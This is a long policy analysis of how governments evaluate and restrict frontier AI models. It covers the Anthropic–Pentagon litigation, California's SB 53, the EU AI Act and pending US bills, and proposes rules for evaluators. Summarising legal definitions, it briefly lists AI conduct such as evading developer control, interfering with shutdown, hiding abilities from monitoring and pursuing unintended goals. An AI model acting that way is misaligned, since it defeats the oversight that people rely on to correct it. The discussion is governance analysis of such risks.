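The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, and not because it supported more regulation of AI. He found "ample support" for the security risk, since Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. (Lin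 attached little weight to that dispute, because Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic didn't object.)

The wording of the two laws may explain why one designation survived and the other didn't, but not the disagreement about the government's motive. Katsas's account fits the negotiations, where the contract term was plainly the obstacle. Lin's account better explains why the Pentagon didn't just cancel the contract, and why the government announced the punishment on social media before anyone had written a risk assessment.

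Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree because it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive since 2018.

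No court has decided whether the government discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint. Anthropic made that claim, but Lin didn't need to rule on it. She also didn't decide whether a model's safeguards are protected expression. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) argued that they are, with the support of the Cato Institute and others. If that is right, a government that orders a company to remove a safeguard has to justify interfering with the company's speech.

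### Buyer or regulator

Courts give the government more freedom when it manages its own contracts than when it regulates everybody else. A contractor still has free-speech rights, but judges weigh them against the agency's interest in doing its work well. The government asked for this more lenient test, but Lin refused because the measures against Anthropic exercised "sovereign power, not contractual power". They banned the company from agencies with no role in national security and, as written, required defense contractors to stop doing even unrelated private business with it. They also made a public example of the company, which only makes sense as a way to influence others. Lin added that Anthropic would have won under the lenient test too.

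By this reasoning, the government acts as a buyer when its decision affects only what goes into its own systems. The "woke AI" order is close to that, but it becomes more like regulation as clauses such as the Energy Department's spread through the industry. The exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld is narrower than the president's ban, but it also keeps Anthropic out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon.

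The distinction is less useful when one customer is this powerful. Tillipman observes that the government is the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules and controls access to federal business. Other developers saw what happened to Anthropic after it refused. The Center for American Progress points out that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work about a day after the government acted. In June a presidential memorandum directed defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies, even if officials don't accuse those companies of sabotage.

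### What happens to the findings

The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic, installed its models after they passed testing, and documented no supply-chain concern before March 2026. Officials still excluded the company, relying on their distrust of it rather than on the test results.

Test results can also do harm when another government office uses them. A military buyer may count a model's refusals of dangerous requests as a defect, even though a safeguard evaluator counts them in the model's favor. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and there is no evidence that the CDC suspected bad faith. The Pentagon's lawyers nevertheless cited the incident repeatedly as a reason to distrust Anthropic. A government evaluator's file on a new model could contain hundreds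 of such refusals, sorted by subject.

High capability scores can also cause problems, because the more capable a model appears, the more reason officials have to insist on their own terms for using it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it.

Evaluation findings could already reach purchasing offices this way. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the General Services Administration (GSA) platform on which federal agencies test and adopt AI. The GSA had removed Claude from USAi as soon as the president gave the order, and it must also apply the neutrality principles to models it buys. The NSA, which decides which models count as covered frontier models, is part of the Defense Department. Tillipman doesn't report that anyone has used CAISI's results to judge a model's politics, but OMB's guidance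 doesn't limit such use. The guidance exempts the development of general methods for testing AI capabilities, so CAISI doesn't have to add political questions to them, but the exemption doesn't cover how a purchasing office uses the results.

Withholding evaluators' transcripts and refusal records from purchasing offices would protect private findings, but developers publish many of their own test results in the system cards that OMB tells agencies to request. Agencies would therefore also need a rule limiting how officials use the results. An official could consult a hacking score to protect a network, but could not cite that score or a record of refusals as evidence of a company's ideology.

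The barrier would have to separate people as well. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the supply-chain risk. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did it instead, and Lin found that this violated the rules. An evaluator should not report to an official who is bargaining with the developer or judging its model's neutrality. The barrier also has to keep evaluators from learning that a company is in political trouble, because they might then test its next model more harshly or delay the result.

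A national security exemption would defeat much of the barrier's purpose, since the NSA and the Pentagon are among the offices that most need to be separated. The barrier would also have to cover contractors, because they pass federal requirements on to their suppliers.

An agency buying a model needs to know whether it will refuse a lawful task in an emergency, and buyers can fairly object that a strict barrier could hide this. The agency can find out by testing the version it plans to buy on the work it plans to do, as the Pentagon already does with Claude. It doesn't need the evaluator's record of what a different version refused to tell an unknown user.

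None of this would have stopped the ban of February 27, which didn't rely on any test result. Anthropic needed a court for that.

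## How California, the EU and bills in Congress define the danger

Most of the limits on evaluators so far depend on an executive order, a minister's letter or an agency's rules, and the people who wrote them can change them. A legislature can set a firmer limit by defining the danger in a statute. California did this in 2025 with SB 53, and members of Congress have since borrowed its definition. The European Union chose a much broader definition, which can treat skill at changing people's political opinions as a danger.

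### More than 50 people or $1 billion

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

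- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

An incident must involve something on the list as well as enough victims. If a chatbot spread a false rumor and 60 people died in the riot that followed, the incident would pass the casualty threshold but wouldn't qualify, because spreading rumors isn't on the list.

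The list also leaves out some technical dangers. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself, but the clause on expert assistance doesn't mention cyber weapons. A model that wrote exploits for a human hacker, which is roughly what worried the Commerce Department about Fable 5, would probably fall outside the definition.

The California bill changed considerably before it passed. An early State Assembly analysis gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to another Assembly analysis, later amendments merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", so the law defines danger by its possible consequences as well as by what a model can do.

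California's SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining the risk thresholds it has set, and to summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. The state doesn't test models or approve releases under the law. Developers also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must restrict access to companies' reports on internal use of their models, but state officials may pass incident reports to other agencies or the federal government if they first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The section on sharing doesn't restrict how recipients use a report, for example in a purchasing dispute.

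From 2027, California's technology department will recommend annual updates to the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers. Its review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so officials can help the law keep up with larger models, but only the legislature can add a new kind of harm. The 2012 rules on dangerous biology research divide responsibility in much the same way.

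### How the exclusion for public information measures uplift

Under SB 53, a model's answer doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if the public can already get the same information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). The Assembly added this exclusion by amendment.

The exclusion makes uplift part of the legal definition. To show that a model's answer is dangerous, an evaluator has to compare it with what the same person could have found without AI, which was also the baseline in the laboratory trial. Reciting a method from a published virology paper doesn't count, but supplying a missing step that no publication contains may count. The born-secret rule for nuclear weapons has no such exclusion.

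SB 53 also excludes other companies' models from its baseline of public sources, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives it too. Anthropic used that kind of comparison to defend Fable 5 in June 2026. There is good reason to reject it, because otherwise the first dangerous release would excuse all later ones. But rejecting it also means a model can count as a catastrophic risk even if withdrawing it would make nobody safer.

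The exclusion measures uplift imperfectly because it concerns information, and a model can also help by finding, combining and explaining information that is already public. AI helped novices far more with computer-based biology problems than the internet alone did, although much of what they needed was presumably online. A developer could argue that the exclusion covers such help. California could answer that a plan tailored to one person's equipment and mistakes is not "substantially similar" to facts scattered across 20 papers. California's reading is closer to the law's purpose, but the wording doesn't settle which reading is correct.

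The exclusion helps free speech under either reading. A model may explain anything a reader can find in a similar form in a library, even if an official finds the subject alarming.

### Why an earlier California reporting law failed

SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information, and California had recently lost a case over another disclosure law, AB 587. That law, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to tell the state attorney general twice a year whether their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. Companies also had to provide any definitions, describe how they enforced their rules, and report how many posts they had acted on.

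The law didn't tell companies to remove anything, and California defended it as a transparency measure. X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued. A trial judge declined to block the law, but in September 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that requiring reports on these categories probably violated the First Amendment.

Courts are lenient when the government makes a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its products. The appeals court held that the reports did not fit this description because people disagree about what counts as hate speech or disinformation. A company that explains how it applies those terms therefore has to express an opinion on a political controversy, in categories chosen by the state. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that California could have pursued transparency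 more narrowly. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce these parts of the law, but companies still had to post their terms of service.

A report on hacking skill is much easier to defend. A company can report whether a model finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones without taking a political position, because the result is a fact. The published framework also lets the company choose its own thresholds, so the company doesn't have to adopt the state's opinion about how much risk is acceptable.

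But besides scores, SB 53 requires a developer to assess whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe, which involves prediction and judgment. A few weeks before the X Corp. ruling, the same appeals court blocked another California law that made online businesses assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material on their services. A developer challenging SB 53 could cite both rulings. California's best answer is that those laws made companies judge whether lawful expression was harmful, while SB 53 concerns weapons, crimes and loss of control. That distinction seems sound to the extent that the assessment covers what a model can do, but it is weaker for an assessment of which biology questions a model refuses.

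The answer would also no longer hold if California added political persuasion to its list. A developer would then have to explain when influencing a voter becomes harmful, which is nearly the same question AB 587 raised about "foreign political interference".

### The EU's systemic risks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the term *systemic risk* for a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, can spread widely, and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".

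The EU's definition sets no minimum number of victims and has no list of ways a model must cause the harm. The Act's introductory text gives examples that include negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". California's list would exclude a risk of false content however great the damage, while an official in the EU can start with the false content and argue about how widely it spreads.

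A Code of Practice from July 2025 makes this more concrete. Following the Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act. It specifies four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

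Under the Code, the question for weapons and cyberattacks is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or increases the damage they can do. This is a test of uplift, like SB 53's exclusion for public information. The Code defines *harmful manipulation* as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It lists persuasion, along with deception and personalized targeting, as a means of distortion, so a developer can't ignore a model's persuasive skill just because its arguments are honest.

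The word "distortion" must therefore separate harmful influence from ordinary campaigning, and applying it requires some idea of what people would properly believe. The AI Act's separate ban on manipulative AI practices is better drafted because it covers only subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

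Signatories also have to look for risks beyond the four. The Code's examples include risks to democratic processes, risks from hateful, radicalizing or false content, and risks to freedom of expression. A company that makes its model refuse more political questions to reduce one of these risks could therefore increase the risk to freedom of expression.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself, including through access to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

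When the Commission uses these powers, it has to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom of expression, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. The AI Act also gives developers procedural rights when the Commission acts against them. But the Act doesn't exclude lawful political speech from the definition of systemic risk. A developer would have to argue that a particular measure was disproportionate, which is harder than pointing out, as it could in California, that persuasion isn't on the list. The Charter gives developers more protection than Chinese companies get, but it leaves more to judges than California's definition does.

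### The FRONTIER Act

Several members of Congress prefer California's approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that an early federal draft, the Great American AI Act, largely matched the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. The draft's sponsors never introduced it as a single bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a narrower bill in July 2026.

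The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps SB 53's thresholds and its three routes to harm but changes the weapons clause. The bill adds cyber weapons, so the clause covers models that help human hackers, which SB 53 missed. It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available", so uplift is part of the clause itself as well as the exclusion for public information, which the bill keeps.

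The two references to public availability don't quite match. Under the exclusion, information from other foundation models again doesn't count as publicly available, but the weapons clause leaves unclear whether help from a competitor's public model counts. A company in Anthropic's position in June would say it does. Congress could prevent this dispute by repeating the exclusion's wording in the weapons clause.

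The bill would also require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, who would assess whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh it. The bill defines catastrophic risk carefully but doesn't say what counts as a benefit. An auditor who considered a model's political answers worthless could therefore rate its benefits lower, although the risks weighed against them would still have to involve weapons, crime or loss of control. Auditors would have reason to be strict, because they could lose their licenses if models they had verified turned out not to meet the standard.

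Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, that lasts up to 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It can request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary must show the company the evidence and carries the burden of proof.

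A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making new findings. The secretary must also publish final orders, with redactions, and notify Congress of every order within three days. Each order must describe the danger and state what would end the restriction, but Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did neither.

These rules are far better than the ones Anthropic faced in June, but they have weaknesses. Apart from certain constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one. A provisional order that ended after 18 days, as the restrictions on Anthropic's models did, would never get ordinary review. The exception covers claims that Section 8 or the secretary's authority under the bill is unconstitutional, but it doesn't clearly cover a company's claim that a particular order was retaliation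 for its opinions. *Freedman* would also require the government to go to court, while the bill requires the company to sue.

The secretary has to prepare a technical assessment before making the finding for a final order, but only if the department has published relevant testing methods, so a secretary who published none could skip the assessment. The secretary also has to consult the department's new head of AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement.

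The bill's most useful protection may be its exclusivity clause, which would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might even apply to an informal request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. A developer could sue over such a request, though its customers apparently could not. The Center for American Progress wants similar safeguards for every restriction, whatever legal authority officials use, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't go that far. An official could avoid Section 8 by citing a different danger, such as the risk that a foreign military would obtain the model, and using the export rules again.

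The bill would also prevent states from imposing new duties on developers to report, audit or disclose catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as targets. The Cato Institute thought an earlier proposal to override state AI laws might benefit free speech. Any such benefit from the FRONTIER Act would be limited, because the bill leaves states free to set conditions for chatbots they buy and to regulate content that could harm children.

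LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the AI bills that cleared a House committee over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

A competing proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is at an earlier stage. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline on November 19. The bill's three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, promise due process and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. They would let states adopt stricter rules, and they were still asking for comments before writing the final text.

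### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was also introduced in July. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict a model or shut it down after a "covered incident". An official would need to determine that an incident had already happened, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets officials act on a risk.

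The text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds of incident, outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

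Only the second requires a minimum amount of harm. The last is especially broad because a model can pursue an unintended goal in trivial ways. The economic threshold could also cover speech. If a chatbot invented a story about a bank and the bank's shares fell by $100 million, an official might call that an incident. The FRONTIER Act doesn't count a fall in share value as property damage.

Companies would also need the technical ability to suspend an account or a pattern of use that the company or the secretary identifies as risking a violation of the law or the product's terms of service. Those terms can prohibit much lawful speech, such as insults or political campaigning. Companies would only have to maintain this ability, and the secretary could order them to use it only after a covered incident and in a proportionate way. But a federal official would have a recognized role in pointing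 out users who might break a company's speech rules, which is uncomfortably close to the role of the Rhode Island commission in *Bantam Books*. Deleting the words "or the terms of service" would remove this problem without making it harder to shut down a dangerous model.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the order would remain in force unless the court intervened. The bill sets no expiration date for orders and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, doesn't require the secretary to publish them.

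### A statute for the testing center

A third bill would give the government's testing center a basis in law. Obernolte and four colleagues introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 18. A week later the House Science Committee approved it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice what Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte thought the center needed $100 million but withdrew an amendment to provide it.

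Transformer argues that a statute would help protect the center from political influence. The statute would make the center harder to abolish but would do little to narrow its work. The version that the U.S. House of Representatives drafted for the committee would have the center evaluate risks to national or economic security, "including" cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The center could also evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system, as determined by the Director".

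The bill would expand the center's political role through one change in wording. The center's 2025 mandate is to look for malign foreign influence arising from adversaries' AI systems. The bill refers to "malign foreign activity that results from artificial intelligence systems" and does not specify whose systems. The center could cite that clause to grade American models on how often they repeat Chinese or Russian claims.

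The bill is stricter about powers and findings. The center would have no authority to regulate, and no government could use information provided by a developer to regulate that developer's related activity. But the ban doesn't mention purchasing, so the Pentagon could still try to use such information against a supplier. It also isn't clear whether the ban covers the center's own test results. Publishing evaluations would be optional, so the director could stop publishing reports, as happened in 2026. The whole section would expire after five years.

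### A persuasive model under each definition

Suppose a company trains a very large model that is unusually good at changing people's political opinions but poor at hacking, and its advice on biology is useless. It argues equally well for the left and the right, and only when a user asks.

| Law or bill | Would its persuasive skill count as a danger? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Persuasion isn't one of the three routes to harm |
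| EU AI Act | Possibly | Negative effects on "the society as a whole" |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer would have to assess it | "Harmful manipulation" |
| FRONTIER Act | No | The same three routes as SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not by itself | An unintended goal, or unintended conduct that causes enough damage |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The center could test it but not restrict it | "Any relevant" system |

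SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would cover some uses of the same skill. If the model, acting without human oversight, talked thousands of investors out of more than $1 billion in a single fraud, that would be theft by false pretense. A prosecutor could prove the fraud without judging the quality of the model's political arguments.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the result depends on who chose the goal. A campaign that told the model to argue for a tax cut would be using it as intended. If the model promoted the tax cut to people who asked for homework help, it would be pursuing a goal that nobody had given it. An official would have good reason to investigate that, whether the model favored a tax cut or a tax increase. But to prove that the model had an unintended goal, the official would have to examine its political answers and distinguish such a goal from an ordinary slant left over from training.

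Only the EU's rules treat skill at political argument as a possible danger in itself. A developer could respond by labeling AI-written messages or blocking automated campaigns, neither of which depends on a political opinion. It could also train the model to argue less well about politics. That would reduce the measured risk but also weaken a tool that citizens can lawfully use to make their case.

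California's definition, by contrast, risks excluding serious harms. If an AI model helped a government or a wealthy donor manipulate an election, the manipulation wouldn't count as catastrophic under SB 53, however many votes it changed. California would have to rely on its election and fraud laws or pass a new law, and legislators would have to defend the new law's effect on speech openly.

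## Rules for criteria, findings and decision rights, and how they fare on real tests

A closed list of harms like California's keeps political opinions out of an evaluator's criteria but does little to control who uses the results. Some of the other cases limit findings or decisions better but limit criteria less well.

| Case | Criterion | Who sees the findings | Who decides | Review | Did the limit hold? |
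|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland film board | "Moral and proper" films | The exhibitor, and courts on appeal | The board | The exhibitor has to sue | No. Courts cleared films that the board had rejected |
| Bolton's book | Classified information on eight listed subjects | Officials, and a judge in private | By custom a career official, then a political appointee | The author has to sue before publishing | Partly. Two reviewers applied it and disagreed |
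| US biology research | Listed agents and effects until 2026 | Universities and funding agencies | The funding agency | No appeal in the 2026 policy | Until officials dropped the list of agents |
| China's filing test | 31 risks, including political ones | The company and the internet regulator | The internet regulator | No appeal in the Measures | There was no limit on political content |
| UK institute (AISI) | Security, with no "focus" on bias or free speech | Developers, officials and often the public | Nobody. AISI can't block a release | Questions from Parliament | Mostly, though AISI studies political persuasion |
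| US center (CAISI) | "Demonstrable" risks, and foreign influence from adversaries' models | The public until June 2026, then mostly officials | Other agencies and Congress | None | The mandate allowed political scoring of Chinese models |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking skill above a secret threshold | Officials, and developers if officials choose | The NSA decides which models are covered | The order creates no right to sue | The criterion has no known breach. The ban on licensing is in doubt |
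| Export letter to Anthropic | Risk of foreign military use | Officials. The letter contained no evidence | The Commerce Secretary | Mainly constitutional claims | No. A private letter replaced the public list |
| "Woke AI" order | Truthfulness and "ideological neutrality" | Purchasing agencies | Each agency | Vendors get time to fix a violation | Unknown |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | Sabotage or manipulation of military systems | Officials, then the courts | The Defense Secretary | Federal courts | Disputed. Two courts disagree about the motive |
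| California's SB 53 | Three routes to mass harm | State officials, and the public in summary | The developer | Only the legislature can add a harm | Too new to tell |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, including to "society as a whole" | The European Commission | The Commission | EU courts | Too new to tell |

Written criteria constrained officials fairly well when officials applied them. The White House had to argue that Bolton's book contained secrets, and no official is known to have designated a model under Executive Order 14409 because of its opinions. But officials could avoid a criterion by giving the decision to someone else, as O'Brien did with Bolton's book, or by using a different legal power, as Lutnick did with Anthropic's models. The executive branch deleted the list of agents from the biology rules, which it could do because it had written the list.

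The table doesn't show how often limits fail, because a limit that works without dispute attracts less attention than a lawsuit. Some entries are also debatable. Grossi (2026), in *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight*, calls the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic "punishment for protected speech", while the D.C. Circuit saw Anthropic as a company that had refused an essential contract term.

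### What reformers propose

Reformers disagree most about whether testing should be mandatory. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues for a mandatory review before release, at least for hacking skill, because a voluntary scheme can't bind a developer that is reckless or changes its mind. EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, opposes restrictions on publishing any unclassified software.

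The Cato Institute dislikes government approval too, but Londoño thinks the current system may be worse than a formal one, because even an agency like the Food and Drug Administration would have to publish its reasoning, hear appeals and stay within powers Congress had defined. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", meant to lead to a standard for self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) welcomed it as largely positive but said it left other questions open.

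There is more agreement about procedure. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review for any restriction, including one on an open-weight model. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Cato's Frazier (2026) judges the export order by four principles: people should know the rules, know them before they act, answer only to officials with clear authority, and be treated the same as others in the same position. Frazier argues that, by the last principle, the administration should have written to other companies with similar models. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

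The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the concern that the NSA both helps set the threshold for covered models and decides which models pass it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It suggests bringing in nonprofit research centers that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

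An earlier memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes a much larger testing center with a five-year authorization. Congress's auditors would review the center's scope after three years, and the National Academies would examine its science. These reviews are useful checks, but the memo would also make its director the president's principal adviser on AI risk, which puts the evaluator very close to the person deciding. The memo also expresses hope that hiring Americans will make AI standards "reflect American values", a phrase a later official could use to justify political tests.

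Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposes that the government select developers for review instead of individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on its computing power and the software around it. This makes technical sense, but officials are more likely to have political opinions about a company than about a model's hacking score. OpenAI published a blueprint in June 2026 that would write state laws such as SB 53 into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

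The Cato Institute wants AI standards to be content-neutral but doesn't explain how anyone would check that they are. The rules below include a way to check. Those marked "new" are original, and the others adapt a case or a published proposal.

### Rules for criteria

- Evaluators may test only for harms on a closed list in a statute.
- A result counts as dangerous only if the model gives people a stated amount of uplift.
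- If a test involves a political subject, reversing the political side must not change the score (new).

The closed list comes from SB 53, with the FRONTIER Act's addition of cyber weapons. It would cover help with weapons that could cause mass casualties; serious cyberattacks and other listed crimes that a model commits without human oversight; and a model's escape from human control. The film board and China's regulator show what officials can do with open-ended words such as "moral" or "harmful".

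The uplift rule needs a baseline. SB 53 compares a model's information with what people can find without AI, whereas Anthropic compared Fable 5 with competitors' models. Officials need the first comparison to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to deserve attention, and the second to judge whether withdrawing it would make anyone safer (new). They should be required to have evidence from the second before they restrict a model.

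Under this rule, the government could have kept testing Fable 5 in June. To force the model off the market, officials would have had to show that the jailbreak gave attackers something they couldn't get from Claude Haiku 4.5 or Kimi K2.7. Officials could restrict every model with the same ability in a single order, as Frazier's principle of equal treatment requires, so one dangerous release wouldn't have to excuse the next. But they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so for some abilities a restriction would come too late.

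The government should also have to prove the uplift, as *Freedman* requires of film censors. Who bears the burden of proof matters when the evidence is weak, as in the laboratory trial with novices, which wouldn't let the government prove danger or a company prove safety. When the possible harm is a pandemic, an inconclusive result could justify more tests and a short delay, but not an indefinite ban.

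### How the swap test works

Evaluators rewrite each prompt that takes a political side so that it takes the opposite side, and change nothing else. The paired prompts in OMB's purchasing guidance and the balanced positions in AISI's persuasion study test models in much the same way. The new requirement is that evaluators would have to show that their own test is fair before officials could rely on it.

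A difference in scores can come from the test or from the model, so evaluators should check the scoring first. They write pairs of answers that are equally detailed and well argued but take opposite sides, and give them to the human or software graders. If the graders favor one side, the test fails and needs fixing.

Evaluators then swap the prompts given to the model. If the grading is fair but the model does better on one side, the model probably has a slant. Evaluators should report its average score across both sides but not the difference between them, because publishing the difference would create the ranking of political opinions that the rules are meant to prevent.

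Evaluators should choose a margin beforehand, such as 5 percentage points, and pass the scoring only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the average difference falls within it. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a tiny test would almost always find that. With *n* pairs whose differences have a standard deviation of *s*, the interval extends about 1.96 × *s*/√*n* on each side of the average. If *s* is 50 points, 500 pairs give an interval of 4.4 points each way, so the scoring passes only if the average difference is below about 0.6 points. With 2,000 pairs, that limit rises to about 2.8 points.

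A test can treat both sides equally and still be content review. For example, a regulator that made chatbots refuse all questions about elections would favor neither side but would suppress a great deal of speech. The closed list has to exclude that kind of test.

Some statements also have no fair opposite. If one answer describes a massacre accurately and the other denies it happened, a grader who prefers the first isn't biased. But a test that depends on such choices grades accuracy on a political subject, so it is a content evaluation and shouldn't affect a model's release. Even for ordinary policy disputes, people writing the pairs often write weak arguments for positions they dislike, so writers from both sides should approve each pair.

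### Rules for findings

- Evaluators report capability scores with confidence ranges and the main limitations of the test.
- They don't keep or share transcripts on political subjects (new).
- Officials may use findings only to deal with the listed harms.
- Each evaluation that contributes to an official decision has a public summary, with a classified annex if necessary.

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, and the newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence ranges are roughly 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview and 26% to 88% for the newer version. The newer version may well be better, but an official couldn't conclude from these runs alone that it was twice as dangerous.

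The ban on other uses is mainly a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which government lawyers used Claude's refusals at the CDC as evidence against the company. Unlike the narrower ban in the AI Security and Innovation Act, it should clearly cover purchasing and the evaluators' own results, and a company should be able to get a decision overturned if officials relied on a forbidden finding (new).

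The case for a public summary comes from the seven secret pages of the White House framework. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. They also pointed out that Congress needs this information to write its own law.

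A summary should name the harm, explain the threshold in plain language, give the review dates and identify who made the decision. The test tasks, attack methods and exact cutoff can go in the annex. If publishing the summary early would expose an unreleased product, the government could wait until the product launches or the model is restricted, whichever comes first.

The summary should also say that a good result doesn't certify a model as safe. Londoño asks in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* whether a company could still be liable if it made a false safety claim and the government then approved its model. A statute should say that the company can still be liable (new), because otherwise companies might treat the review as protection from lawsuits.

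### Rules for decision rights

- The people who test a model don't decide what happens to it, and don't work for anyone negotiating with its developer.
- Whoever decides must give written reasons, cite the evaluators' findings and explain any disagreement with them.
- Every restriction has a deadline for review and an expiration date.
- The government has to go to court quickly and prove its case.
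- Only the legislature can permanently add a harm to the list, after a public debate.
- These rules apply to every restriction based on a model's dangerous capabilities, whatever legal power officials use.

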